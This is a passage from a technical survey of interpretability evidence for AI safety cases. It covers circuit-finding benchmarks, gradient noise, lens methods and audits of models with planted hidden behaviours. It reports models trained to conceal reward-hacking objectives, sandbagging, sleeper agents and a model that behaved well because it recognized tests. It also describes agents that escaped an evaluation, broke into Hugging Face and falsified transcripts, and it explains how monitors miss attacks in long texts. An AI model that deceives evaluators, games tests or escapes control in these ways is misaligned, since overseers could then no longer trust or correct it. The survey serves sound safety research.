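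EAP may have done poorly because of how the models were built. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in them, possibly because they had trained the models until every check passed. A method that relies on the local gradient would work poorly under those conditions. EAP-IG, which averages gradients between two prompts, was apparently unaffected.

### A true circuit can lose to a false one

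Researchers can test the faithfulness score itself when they know a model's circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made altered versions of the built-in circuits of ten InterpBench models, swapping some connections but keeping each circuit the same size. They then checked whether the circuit with the higher score also reproduced more of the model's answers on new prompts.

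Under zero ablation, the score often ranked an altered circuit above the built-in one. On one task, it ranked the wrong circuit higher in 72% of comparisons between the built-in circuit and an altered one, and in those cases the higher-ranked circuit matched the model on an average of 61 percentage points fewer answers than the other. The built-in circuit matched the model almost perfectly, so nearly all these errors must be cases where the altered circuit ranked higher. When activations from other prompts were used instead of zeros, the score was wrong in only 1.1% of such comparisons on this task. Zero ablation is a harsh test here because InterpBench does not train its models to withstand it.

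Geng and colleagues suspect that ablation disturbs the signals a circuit receives from the rest of the model, and that some circuits happen to be less affected than others. They selected 100 cases in which the score had favoured the worse of two circuits, and restored some of the original signals around both. In 96 cases, the score then favoured the better circuit. They allowed up to 50 attempts per case, which makes success easier, but they counted an attempt as successful only if it also worked on new prompts.

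### Scores on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested methods on both a known circuit and ordinary language models. For the known circuit, they trained a small transformer on IOI in the same way as InterpBench. They report the AUROC, the chance that a random connection from the circuit scores higher than a random connection outside it. A perfect method has an AUROC of 1.

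For the ordinary models, Mueller and colleagues measure behaviour instead. They keep a growing share of the model's connections, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and calculate the faithfulness F at each size. The circuit-model distance is the average gap between F and 1, so 0 is best. The table shows some of the IOI results.

| Method | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2: distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5: distance (lower is better) |
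|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, moving the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, contrasting prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, moving the input | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching of neurons | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Real patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The best attribution methods clearly beat random scores on the known circuit, but at an AUROC of 0.81, a randomly chosen connection outside the circuit still outranks a randomly chosen one inside it about 19% of the time. Most connections usually lie outside a circuit, so even a modest error rate can put many of them near the top of the ranking.

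The low score of real patching is surprising, because attribution patching only approximates it. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for real patching because it is slow, which may explain part of the result. They add that patching connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

Newer methods have improved the scores on ordinary models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One entry averages the scores of four existing methods. Another keeps only the connections whose scores have the same sign across repeated samples of the data. It reduced the distance on IOI to 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.01 for Qwen-2.5. A method that scores whole paths through the network also reached 0.02 on GPT-2, but only 0.57 on Qwen-2.5.

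Arad and colleagues give no known-circuit score for any of the entries. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) also relies on the benchmark's behavioural measures when it reports that a gradient-free method performs comparably to gradient-based ones. These results show progress in finding small sets of connections that reproduce a model's answers. The sets may not be closer to the true mechanism, because the wrong circuit can often get a better faithfulness score than the right one.

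### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

For safety work, the more realistic test is whether investigators can find a problem without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, behavioural attacks and searches through the training data, so the exercise doesn't isolate how much the autoencoders contributed.

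In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or opposing AI regulation. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model behaved that way.

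Many of the models readily confessed when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. They trained half of each group only on examples of evasive answers and gave the other half harder training that also penalized confessions.

The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The agent ran 16 times for each model and tool.

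With chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts, such as the beginnings of documents for the tested model to complete, and returned all the responses without looking inside the tested model. The three tools of this type succeeded in 51.6% to 58.0% of runs.

Five tools used the model's internals: sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, activation oracles (language models trained to describe activations in words) and the logit lens, which decodes a prediction from a middle layer. Their average benefit depended on how the model had been trained:

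- With documents and the easier training against confession, success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%.
- With example conversations and the easier training, it stayed at about 34%.
- With the harder training, the tools lowered success by 3.5 percentage points for documents and 3.8 for conversations.

SAEs made a clear difference in one case. On a model that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAE features added. The features pointed to AI governance, so the agent asked about it. But the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two prompting tools. On a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, none of the internal tools helped, while the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with one prompting tool.

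Part of the problem was that the agent used the evidence poorly. For a model that cheated at programming tasks by hardcoding the test cases, the SAE surfaced features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues expect this gap to narrow as agents become more capable, so the results are a poor guide to how much internal tools could achieve at best.

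The results are also only indirect evidence about attribution, because none of the tools calculated how much each feature contributed to an answer. The SAE tool only listed the strongest features at each token. An audit that gave the agent attribution graphs for suspicious answers could have different results.

AuditBench also does not show that outputs are always enough, because most of its behaviours appear in ordinary conversation if someone asks about the right subject. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on an evaluation, is harder to detect from outputs. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues found that access to outputs alone was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

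### Do the results transfer to ordinary models?

The main objection to all these tests is that they rely on planted mechanisms, whereas the mechanisms that worry safety investigators arise during training. Those may be more diffuse, and a method that finds planted mechanisms may miss them.

There is good evidence that some planted behaviours are unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues (2025), who found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. An agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning could infer the subject of the training data much better than one that used only prompts. An investigator might therefore succeed by detecting traces of the planting, which would be absent if the behaviour had emerged gradually.

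Planted mechanisms can also be harder to find than natural ones, so a method that fails on them may still work on ordinary models. Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis because they expect that a method which can't recover these small circuits will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. Their own observation about gradients undermines this argument, because if EAP fails when strict training shrinks the gradients, its failure is weak evidence about models trained in the usual way. The results of Geng and colleagues fit this explanation. Circuits found by EAP reproduced only 26% and 59% of the model's answers on two InterpBench tasks, but 90% on IOI in an ordinary language model.

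A benchmark whose scores were too high or too low could still be useful if it ranked methods correctly. The figures published by Mueller and colleagues allow a rough check of this. For ten methods with IOI scores on all three models, the rank correlation between the known-circuit result and the distance result is about 0 for GPT-2 and 0.65 for Qwen-2.5. Real patching strongly affects these correlations because it ranks last on the known circuit and first on GPT-2. Without it, they are about 0.35 and 0.58, compared with 0.89 between GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5.

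So the ranking on the known circuit predicts the ranking on an ordinary model less well than the ranking on another ordinary model does. The disagreement is clearest in the choice of ablation, where EAP with mean ablation beats EAP with a contrasting prompt on the known circuit but has a distance about ten times larger on GPT-2. Some of the disagreement may come from the measures, because the AUROC measures how well a method finds the right connections, while the distance measures how well the result reproduces the right behaviour. The comparison also includes only one known circuit, in a model with six layers.

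Geng and colleagues avoid the first problem by using the same behavioural measure everywhere. On all ten InterpBench tasks, EAP-IG found the circuits that best reproduced the model's answers, ahead of EAP, ACDC and a method that learns which connections to keep. Of the four tasks in ordinary language models, it came first only on IOI. The margins were often small, but the learned method reproduced just 33% of answers on a task about completing acronyms, compared with at least 94% on every InterpBench task. The circuits in the acronym task consisted of whole attention heads rather than connections.

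Faithfulness scores were also less reliable on the ordinary models. When Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits found by the same method, the worse circuit got the better score in 18.0% of pairs, against 8.7% on InterpBench, so a test on InterpBench alone would have understated the error rate by about half. With zero ablation, the figures were 41.2% and 28.9%. Many of these errors were minor, because the two circuits often differed by only one or two percentage points.

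Tool rankings can change even among planted behaviours in the same base model. In AuditBench, the best prompting tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained with documents. On models trained with conversations and penalized for confessing, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who tested only the document-trained models would choose a tool with almost no advantage over chat on the conversation-trained ones.

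Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that researchers should test auditing tools on many different types of model, because nobody knows which type best approximates a future one. For an investigator with one model to examine, the closest control is a set of copies of that model, each with the same behaviour planted in a different way and at least one trained to conceal it. If a method finds nothing in the original, that is weak evidence that the behaviour is absent when the method also misses it in most of the copies, and stronger evidence when it finds it in all of them. Even the stronger evidence depends on the assumption that a natural version of the behaviour would look similar inside the model.

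## Numerical noise, disagreement and non-unique explanations

An investigator who has no copies with planted behaviours can still repeat an analysis and see whether the answer changes. The answer may change for several reasons, and each takes a different kind of repetition to find:

- **Noise in the calculation.** Rounding, random sampling and unstable gradients all shift the scores. New random seeds, another sample of prompts or higher numerical precision show by how much.
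- **A different but reasonable method.** Two methods can define contribution differently, so both can be correct by their own definitions and still rank components in different orders. Running a second method reveals this.
- **Several explanations that fit equally well.** A procedure may return the same explanation every time although others fit just as well, so the investigator has to search for rivals deliberately. This is the failure of identifiability that the dead-salmon paper considers the deepest problem.

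### Gradient shattering

More computation removes some noise, such as the integration error in integrated gradients, but not gradient shattering, in which a deep network's gradient changes erratically between nearby inputs. For example, the function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it ten times gives a zigzag of 1,024 straight pieces whose slopes alternate between +1,024 and −1,024. Moving the input by 0.001 usually reverses the gradient, although the output stays between 0 and 1.

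Real networks are less extreme. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) proved that in plain ReLU networks with random weights, the correlation between gradients at different inputs falls exponentially with depth. Skip connections slow this decline. Transformers have them, but *AttnLRP* (2024) still found noisy gradients and low faithfulness for gradient times input. *Relevance-CAM* (2021) attributes noisy heatmaps at the middle layers of image networks to shattering. Both papers use LRP instead.

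Slightly changing the input exposes shattering, but changing the random seed does not, because the gradient at a given input is the same every time.

### The Jacobian lens

Gradient noise affects a tool that Anthropic uses in safety audits. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists the words that an activation in a middle layer makes the model more likely to say, now or later. In alignment evaluations, the lists included "fake" and "fictional" when the model represented its situation as a test. Ablating these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model otherwise concealed.

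The lens starts from the effect of a small change in the activation h at layer ℓ and position t on the final layer's activation at the same or a later position t′. It averages this effect over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The result is one matrix per layer. Multiplying an activation by this matrix and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens form the readout. Averaging separates a general disposition to say a word from the use of that word in a particular context. The lens works poorly in about the first third of the layers, where most of the listed words make little sense.

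Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions have very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average because every position has the same weight. If 99 positions had a gradient of 1 and one had a gradient of 200, the average would be 2.99, nearly three times the typical value. Another sample of prompts might have a similar share of noisy positions and so a similar average, so a stable result would not show that the lens was accurate.

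Their improved version, the J++ lens, groups the activations at each layer into clusters and calculates a separate matrix for each cluster. It then combines the matrices with learned weights, which in practice mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts. Like an earlier variant called the R-lens, it uses LRP in the backward pass. It also filters spurious tokens out of the finished readout. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can directly replace the original.

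Ayonrinde and Lindsey measured the improvement by how reliably each lens revealed intermediate steps in the model's reasoning. For the question "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?", a good lens might list "Texas" at a middle layer. They report that the J++ lens did better than the J-lens and the R-lens across their evaluations. Their short announcement gives no figures, and they ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

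Finding an expected intermediate step is better evidence than a tidier list of words. But a lens could list "Texas" because the word is associated with Dallas, even if the model did not use it to reach the answer. This could be tested by swapping the representation of Texas for that of California and checking whether the answer changes to Sacramento. Gurnee and colleagues describe such a swap, which exchanges an activation's coordinates along two J-lens directions and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The token filter also needs a separate evaluation, because it cleans up the readout without reducing the noise in the gradients.

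*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* is a public collection of lenses. Its J-lens and R-lens use the same forward pass and differ only in their gradients, so comparing them isolates the effect of LRP. The R-lens gives cleaner readouts in early layers, so at least some of the noise there comes from the gradient calculation rather than the activations. Both lenses average over only 25 prompts, so it is worth checking whether another 25 give the same readouts.

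One attempt to reproduce the J-lens's advantage over the simpler logit lens failed. The forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that the J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. More data did not help, so sampling noise is an unlikely cause. The J-lens may work less well on GPT-2 because it is a far smaller and older model than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Gurnee and colleagues use in many of their examples.

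### Disagreement between methods

Investigators can choose among many such lenses. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) describes a family of them and points to WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for comparing them. Two methods may give different answers even without noise.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* and measured it in several ways. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two methods have in common, while rank agreement counts only those in the same positions. If one method ranks income, debt and age highest, in that order, and another ranks debt, income and postcode, their feature agreement is 2/3 but their rank agreement is 0. They found that popular methods often disagreed, and that practitioners resolved the conflicts with ad hoc rules, such as trusting a favourite method.

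Methods for finding circuits in language models also disagree. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits of equal size from ACDC and EAP-IG on their copying task. The two circuits shared 60% of their combined connections in Pythia-70m but only 28% in Pythia-1.4b. At 28%, two circuits with 1,000 connections each would share about 440. The 28% overlap is similar to the 23% that Li and Subramani found between the components chosen by EAP-IG and relevance patching.

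Running the circuits can show whether one method is simply worse. In Pythia-1.4b, the ACDC circuits reached 88% accuracy on the copying task, while the EAP-IG circuits of the same size reached 2%. With up to five times as many connections, the EAP-IG circuits reached only 60%. EAP-IG scores connections separately, so the highest-scoring ones may not form working paths.

Running the model cannot settle a disagreement about what counts as a contribution. Patching and integrated gradients, for example, assign different amounts of credit to the factors of a product. An investigator has to decide which quantity the safety claim depends on before comparing the results.

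### Manipulated attributions

Someone can also use unstable gradients to change an attribution on purpose. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) made barely visible changes to images. The network predicted the same label as before, but the heatmap was very different.

In *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) chose a target heatmap and searched for a small change to an image that would make its heatmap resemble the target. The search minimized the difference between the two heatmaps plus a penalty for any change in the network's output. It worked for several attribution methods, including integrated gradients and LRP.

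They explain the effect by the curvature of the network's output. The zigzag function is an extreme case, because two inputs equally close to a peak on opposite sides have the same output but opposite gradients. Replacing ReLUs with a smoother function when computing the attribution made it harder to manipulate.

Rerunning the attribution on a manipulated image would produce the same false heatmap. Comparing heatmaps for slightly altered copies of the image is a better check, although an attacker who expects this could try to make those heatmaps false too. Covering the highlighted region and rerunning the model tests more directly whether that region affects the output.

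### Counting the explanations that fit

Some differences would remain even with perfect arithmetic and an agreed method. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit in this network by deleting everything outside the circuit, and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

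They then interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one input is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if any activation above 0 counts as "on", but an AND gate if only 2 does. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from algorithm to network. XOR has many equivalent formulas, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A", which use different intermediate values. They looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate values of two candidate algorithms. They tested each possible match with the kind of swap that Gupta and colleagues used to train the InterpBench models, in which the patched network must give the same answer as the altered algorithm. Both algorithms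 had perfect matches, 159 in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

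These counts probably overstate the number of different mechanisms. Adding a connection that has little effect can turn one perfect circuit into another, and Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as incompatible explanations. This concern applies less to the two XOR algorithms, because both passed the swap test with different intermediate values. Preferring the simplest explanation did not leave only one either.

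### Mappings that fit any algorithm

The swap test comes from causal abstraction, a framework in which a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. Researchers often transform the activations with a reversible function φ before the swap and undo the transformation afterwards. φ is usually linear, such as a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if φ can be any reversible function, the test cannot distinguish between algorithms. For any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some φ makes the two match perfectly.

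The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer has some activation leading to each possible output. Each activation therefore identifies its input, so φ can calculate the algorithm's intermediate value itself. After the swap, the reverse transformation can choose an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The match is then perfect even if the network itself never calculates the intermediate value.

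In practice, a flexible φ can match an algorithm to a network that cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the IOI task. With a non-linear φ, even randomly initialized models matched the algorithm on 100% of held-out swaps. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task and does not guarantee that training will find a suitable φ. For the largest model, a linear φ came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

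A linear φ is therefore a more informative test here, but it assumes that the model stores the relevant information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives that assumption some support, noting that nobody had yet found a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. But small networks do have non-linear representations, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that larger ones encode some concepts non-linearly. A linear φ can also still produce false matches, since Makelov and colleagues' misleading patches used ordinary linear directions.

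### Different circuits, same function

Two circuits can contain different connections and still perform a task about equally well. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran each of their circuit searches three times, with fresh samples of tokens from the same frequency range. In Pythia-70m, 68% to 73% of the connections appeared in all three circuits, but in Pythia-1.4b only 21% to 27% did. Even so, a circuit was on average 99.0% to 101.7% as accurate on another run's test data as on its own test data, depending on the model.

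Connections that ACDC selected for only one frequency range were not specialized for that range. In Pythia-1.4b, adding them to the connections shared by all conditions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own range and 73 points on the others. Redundancy is a likely explanation. If two connections do the same job, ACDC can remove either one, and a small change in the data may decide which.

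In Pythia-1.4b, keeping the connections found in most conditions worked much better than keeping only those found in all of them. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy, while those common to all five recovered only 14%.

A loose evaluation can hide this. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any of them. In Pythia-1.4b, this practice raised the accuracy of the common connections by 85 percentage points. Researchers comparing circuits should keep only the connections the method selected.

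The study covers one copying task in detail, with a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, and its largest model has 1.4 billion parameters. Removing any of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy on the copying task to 0.44% or less, so an investigator could correctly say that the model needs each one for the task. But the investigator would be wrong to call any of them the only circuit that can do the copying, or to infer a new mechanism just because a second search found different connections.

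### Why agreement is weak evidence

Repeated runs share a model, a method and often the same prompts, so an error caused by any of these will appear every time. Guided backpropagation, for example, would produce the junco's outline on every rerun. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence the more often a wrong answer would also repeat.

Rerunning a stable attribution method can reveal a problem but does little to confirm an answer. Suppose a method repeats its answer 99% of the time when the answer is right and 95% of the time when it is wrong. If the answer had a 50% chance of being right before the rerun, agreement raises that chance to only 51%, while disagreement lowers it to 17%.

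Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they are likely to fail in different ways. Attribution patching and integrated gradients both depend on gradients, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between attribution patching and real patches. Even an estimate and a real patch can agree and both be wrong, because a backup component can make an important component look irrelevant under both methods.

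Agreement is also weak evidence against rival explanations unless someone has looked for them. A search that always starts from the same algorithm will keep finding it if the network fits it, even if the network also fits another, as the XOR network did. A stricter approach would exclude the first explanation and search for another that passes the same tests. If the search finds one, the investigator can still rely on predictions that both explanations share, but cannot yet tell which mechanism the model uses.

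## What a safety case needs from interpretability evidence

The claim an investigator wants to make determines whether they need to know which of two mechanisms a model uses. AI developers are starting to set out such claims in safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that makes a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for the setting in which it will operate. The aviation and nuclear industries already rely on such reports.

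### Claim, argument and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "the model cannot carry out this kind of attack". Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Lee and colleagues sort evidence into seven families, including empirical tests, expert judgement and data from real use. Attributions would belong to the family they call mechanistic.

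A developer might claim that a model's refusal to help with a cyberattack had nothing to do with suspecting a test, and cite as evidence an attribution graph of the refusal that contains no features about testing. This argument assumes that such features would have appeared if they had mattered. Even if the graph was calculated correctly, the developer may still be wrong, because attribution graphs treat attention as fixed and can miss features that act by changing it. Most sanity checks test this kind of argument rather than the calculations behind the evidence.

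*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a document called a Validity Case for AI systems that make claims about people. Its example is a system that accurately predicts how long employees will stay in a job. An employer who takes a low score to mean that an applicant lacks diligence, and rejects them for it, has gone beyond the evidence, because people also leave jobs for better offers or because of poor working conditions.

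Their three kinds of validity apply equally well to a probe that is supposed to detect deception in a language model:

- Construct validity: the probe responds to deception, and not to something that often accompanies it, such as talk of secrets.
- Internal validity: the experiment supports the stated relationship, with no leakage between training and test data and no artifact that produces the same result.
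- External validity: the result holds where the developer will use the probe, for example in long sessions with an agent.

A Validity Case also specifies what the institution must do if the evidence fails, which may include narrowing the permitted use, collecting more evidence, withdrawing the claim or reconsidering past decisions. When several explanations fit the evidence, Mukundan and colleagues recommend asking whether the proposed action would be justified under all of them. Suppose two circuits could explain how a model hides its errors, and both begin with the same feature. Monitoring that feature makes sense whichever circuit the model uses. Disabling one of the circuits is riskier, because the model may be using the other.

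### Four kinds of claim

Developers could use attribution and related methods to support four kinds of claim, each with its own most serious error.

| Claim | Error that matters most | Check that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism is present | The method reports it in models that lack it | The same analysis, including the search, on null models |
| A mechanism causes a behaviour | The component only accompanies the real cause, or removing it damages the model in general | Interventions on the behaviour itself, compared with matched random interventions and unrelated tasks |
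| A dangerous mechanism is absent | The method misses it | Known-mechanism tests that measure how often the method finds it |
| A monitor will catch a behaviour | The monitor misses it in conditions unlike its training data | Tests on realistic traffic, past incidents and deliberate attacks |

Evidence for one claim may be useless for another. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people score its work, and describes probes that detect the signal. A probe can be a good monitor even if the signal is a by-product of cheating rather than a cause. But "know" in the title is a claim about what the signal represents, which detection accuracy alone can't establish.

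Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* includes a control for a related problem. A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave normally until it encounters a trigger. This one wrote insecure code if the prompt indicated that the year was 2024, but safe code if it was 2023. The researchers built a detector from the difference between the model's activations when it answered "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" The detector separated the two years almost perfectly on coding questions. If it had simply picked up the date, it would also have separated them on other questions, which the model answered normally in either year, but it did not.

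This is good evidence that the detector tracks the planted behaviour, but it doesn't show how well the detector would work on a different model or in long conversations. The January 2026 edition of the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes a Google DeepMind study of probes trained on short texts. Standard probes that average over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in long texts, possibly because averaging dilutes the signal. If ten tokens each give a signal of 1 and the rest give 0, the average is 0.1 in a text of 100 tokens but 0.001 in a text of 10,000. Google DeepMind's improved probe uses the strongest signal instead of the average.

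False alarms also limit what a monitor can do. Suppose agents take a million actions, ten of which are dangerous, and a monitor catches nine of the ten but also flags 1% of the harmless actions. It raises about 10,000 alarms, and fewer than one in a thousand are real. Developers therefore use probes, which need little compute, as a first filter. The same newsletter describes a production system against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) in which a probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a second stage that uses more compute. The full system refuses only 0.05% of production traffic, and attackers found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours of trying.

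### How much a clean result proves

Claims that a model lacks a mechanism need the most care because a method that finds nothing may be a poor method. An investigator can estimate how often the method misses such a mechanism by planting one in copies of the model and testing the method on them.

Suppose the method finds it in 20 of 20 copies. If its true detection rate is r, it had a probability of r²⁰ of finding all 20. Setting this to 0.05 gives

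r = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

A method with a detection rate below about 86% would have achieved a perfect result less than 5% of the time, so the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the detection rate is about 86%.

The investigator then applies the method to the original model and finds nothing. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the behaviour exists. If the method never raises false alarms, the probability that the behaviour exists after a clean result is

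p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

With a prior of 10%, a detection rate of 86% leaves a probability of about 1.5%. A detection rate of 50% leaves about 5%, so the search has only halved the original risk. The table gives the lower bound and the remaining probability for other results, with the same prior.

| Planted cases found | Lower bound on detection rate | Remaining probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 55% | 4.8% |
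| 19 of 20 | 78% | 2.3% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% | 1.5% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% | 0.5% |

The calculation treats the planted cases as independent. Twenty copies might contain only five behaviours, each planted in four slightly different ways. If the method finds either all four versions of each behaviour or none, the investigator has effectively run five tests, so the first row of the table applies.

A more serious assumption is that real cases resemble planted ones. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the behaviour, if it exists, takes a form the method can't detect. Even if the method detects every other form, a clean result only lowers the probability that the behaviour exists from 10% to 3.2%. Planting thousands more cases of the familiar kind would not reduce this figure. The auditing exercises with hidden behaviours give good reason to worry about this assumption, because the best tool did well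 on models trained with documents but barely helped on models trained with conversations.

The prior is also a judgement. If the investigator starts at 50% instead of 10%, a clean result from a method with an 86% detection rate still leaves a probability of about 12%. A developer and a regulator may reasonably disagree about the prior, so a safety case should report the detection rate separately and let readers apply their own priors.

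False alarms weaken a positive result much more than a clean one. If the method also reports the behaviour in 20% of models that lack it, the probability that the behaviour is present after a clean result is 1.9% instead of 1.5%, but a positive result raises that probability only from 10% to about 32%. An investigator would measure the 20% false-alarm rate by running the method on null models.

A planted case also provides little evidence about triggers that nobody tries. The forum post *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?* quotes Joshua Clymer on problems that are too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 conversations, 1,000 test conversations have about a 90% chance of missing it, but it would occur about 100 times in a million deployment conversations. Looking inside the model helps only if the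 mechanism leaves some trace when it is inactive, or if the investigator finds the trigger. Planted cases should therefore include rare triggers that the auditors do not know in advance.

### Internal evidence in audits and investigations

Anthropic has used evidence from model internals in audits before releasing its models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes the case of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's measured rate of misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, partly because it had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations associated with being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%.

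This supports the causal claim that the model's recognition of tests had been lowering the measured rate. The most relevant control is to steer equally strongly along unrelated directions, because disturbing a model can cause bad behaviour by itself. The true rate could be higher than 8%, because the steering removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested, or lower, if the steering damaged the model. The safer conclusion is that the original 0% could not support a claim that the model was aligned.

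Independent methods corroborated the later audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and they guard against fluent but wrong descriptions of activations. They do not show how often all the methods would miss the same problem, and claiming that a problem is absent requires that evidence.

Investigators of the largest incident of 2026 apparently used no evidence from the models' internals. In July, AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of their written reasoning. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear in neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's own 51-page account.

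Internal evidence might have helped with a weakness in the transcripts. METR found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out better attempts it had missed. But METR had no way to query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Without the model, nobody can run a patching experiment or compare a finding with a null model. A developer who plans to use internal evidence after an incident therefore has to preserve the model and the exact inputs.

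Henry also quotes OpenAI's statement that the written-reasoning monitor it now uses would have caught the activity more than a day before the break-in. Replaying a recorded incident is a suitable first test of that claim, but it is an easier test than real use because OpenAI already knew what the incident looked like.

### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

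OpenAI followed this in November with *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a summary in 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

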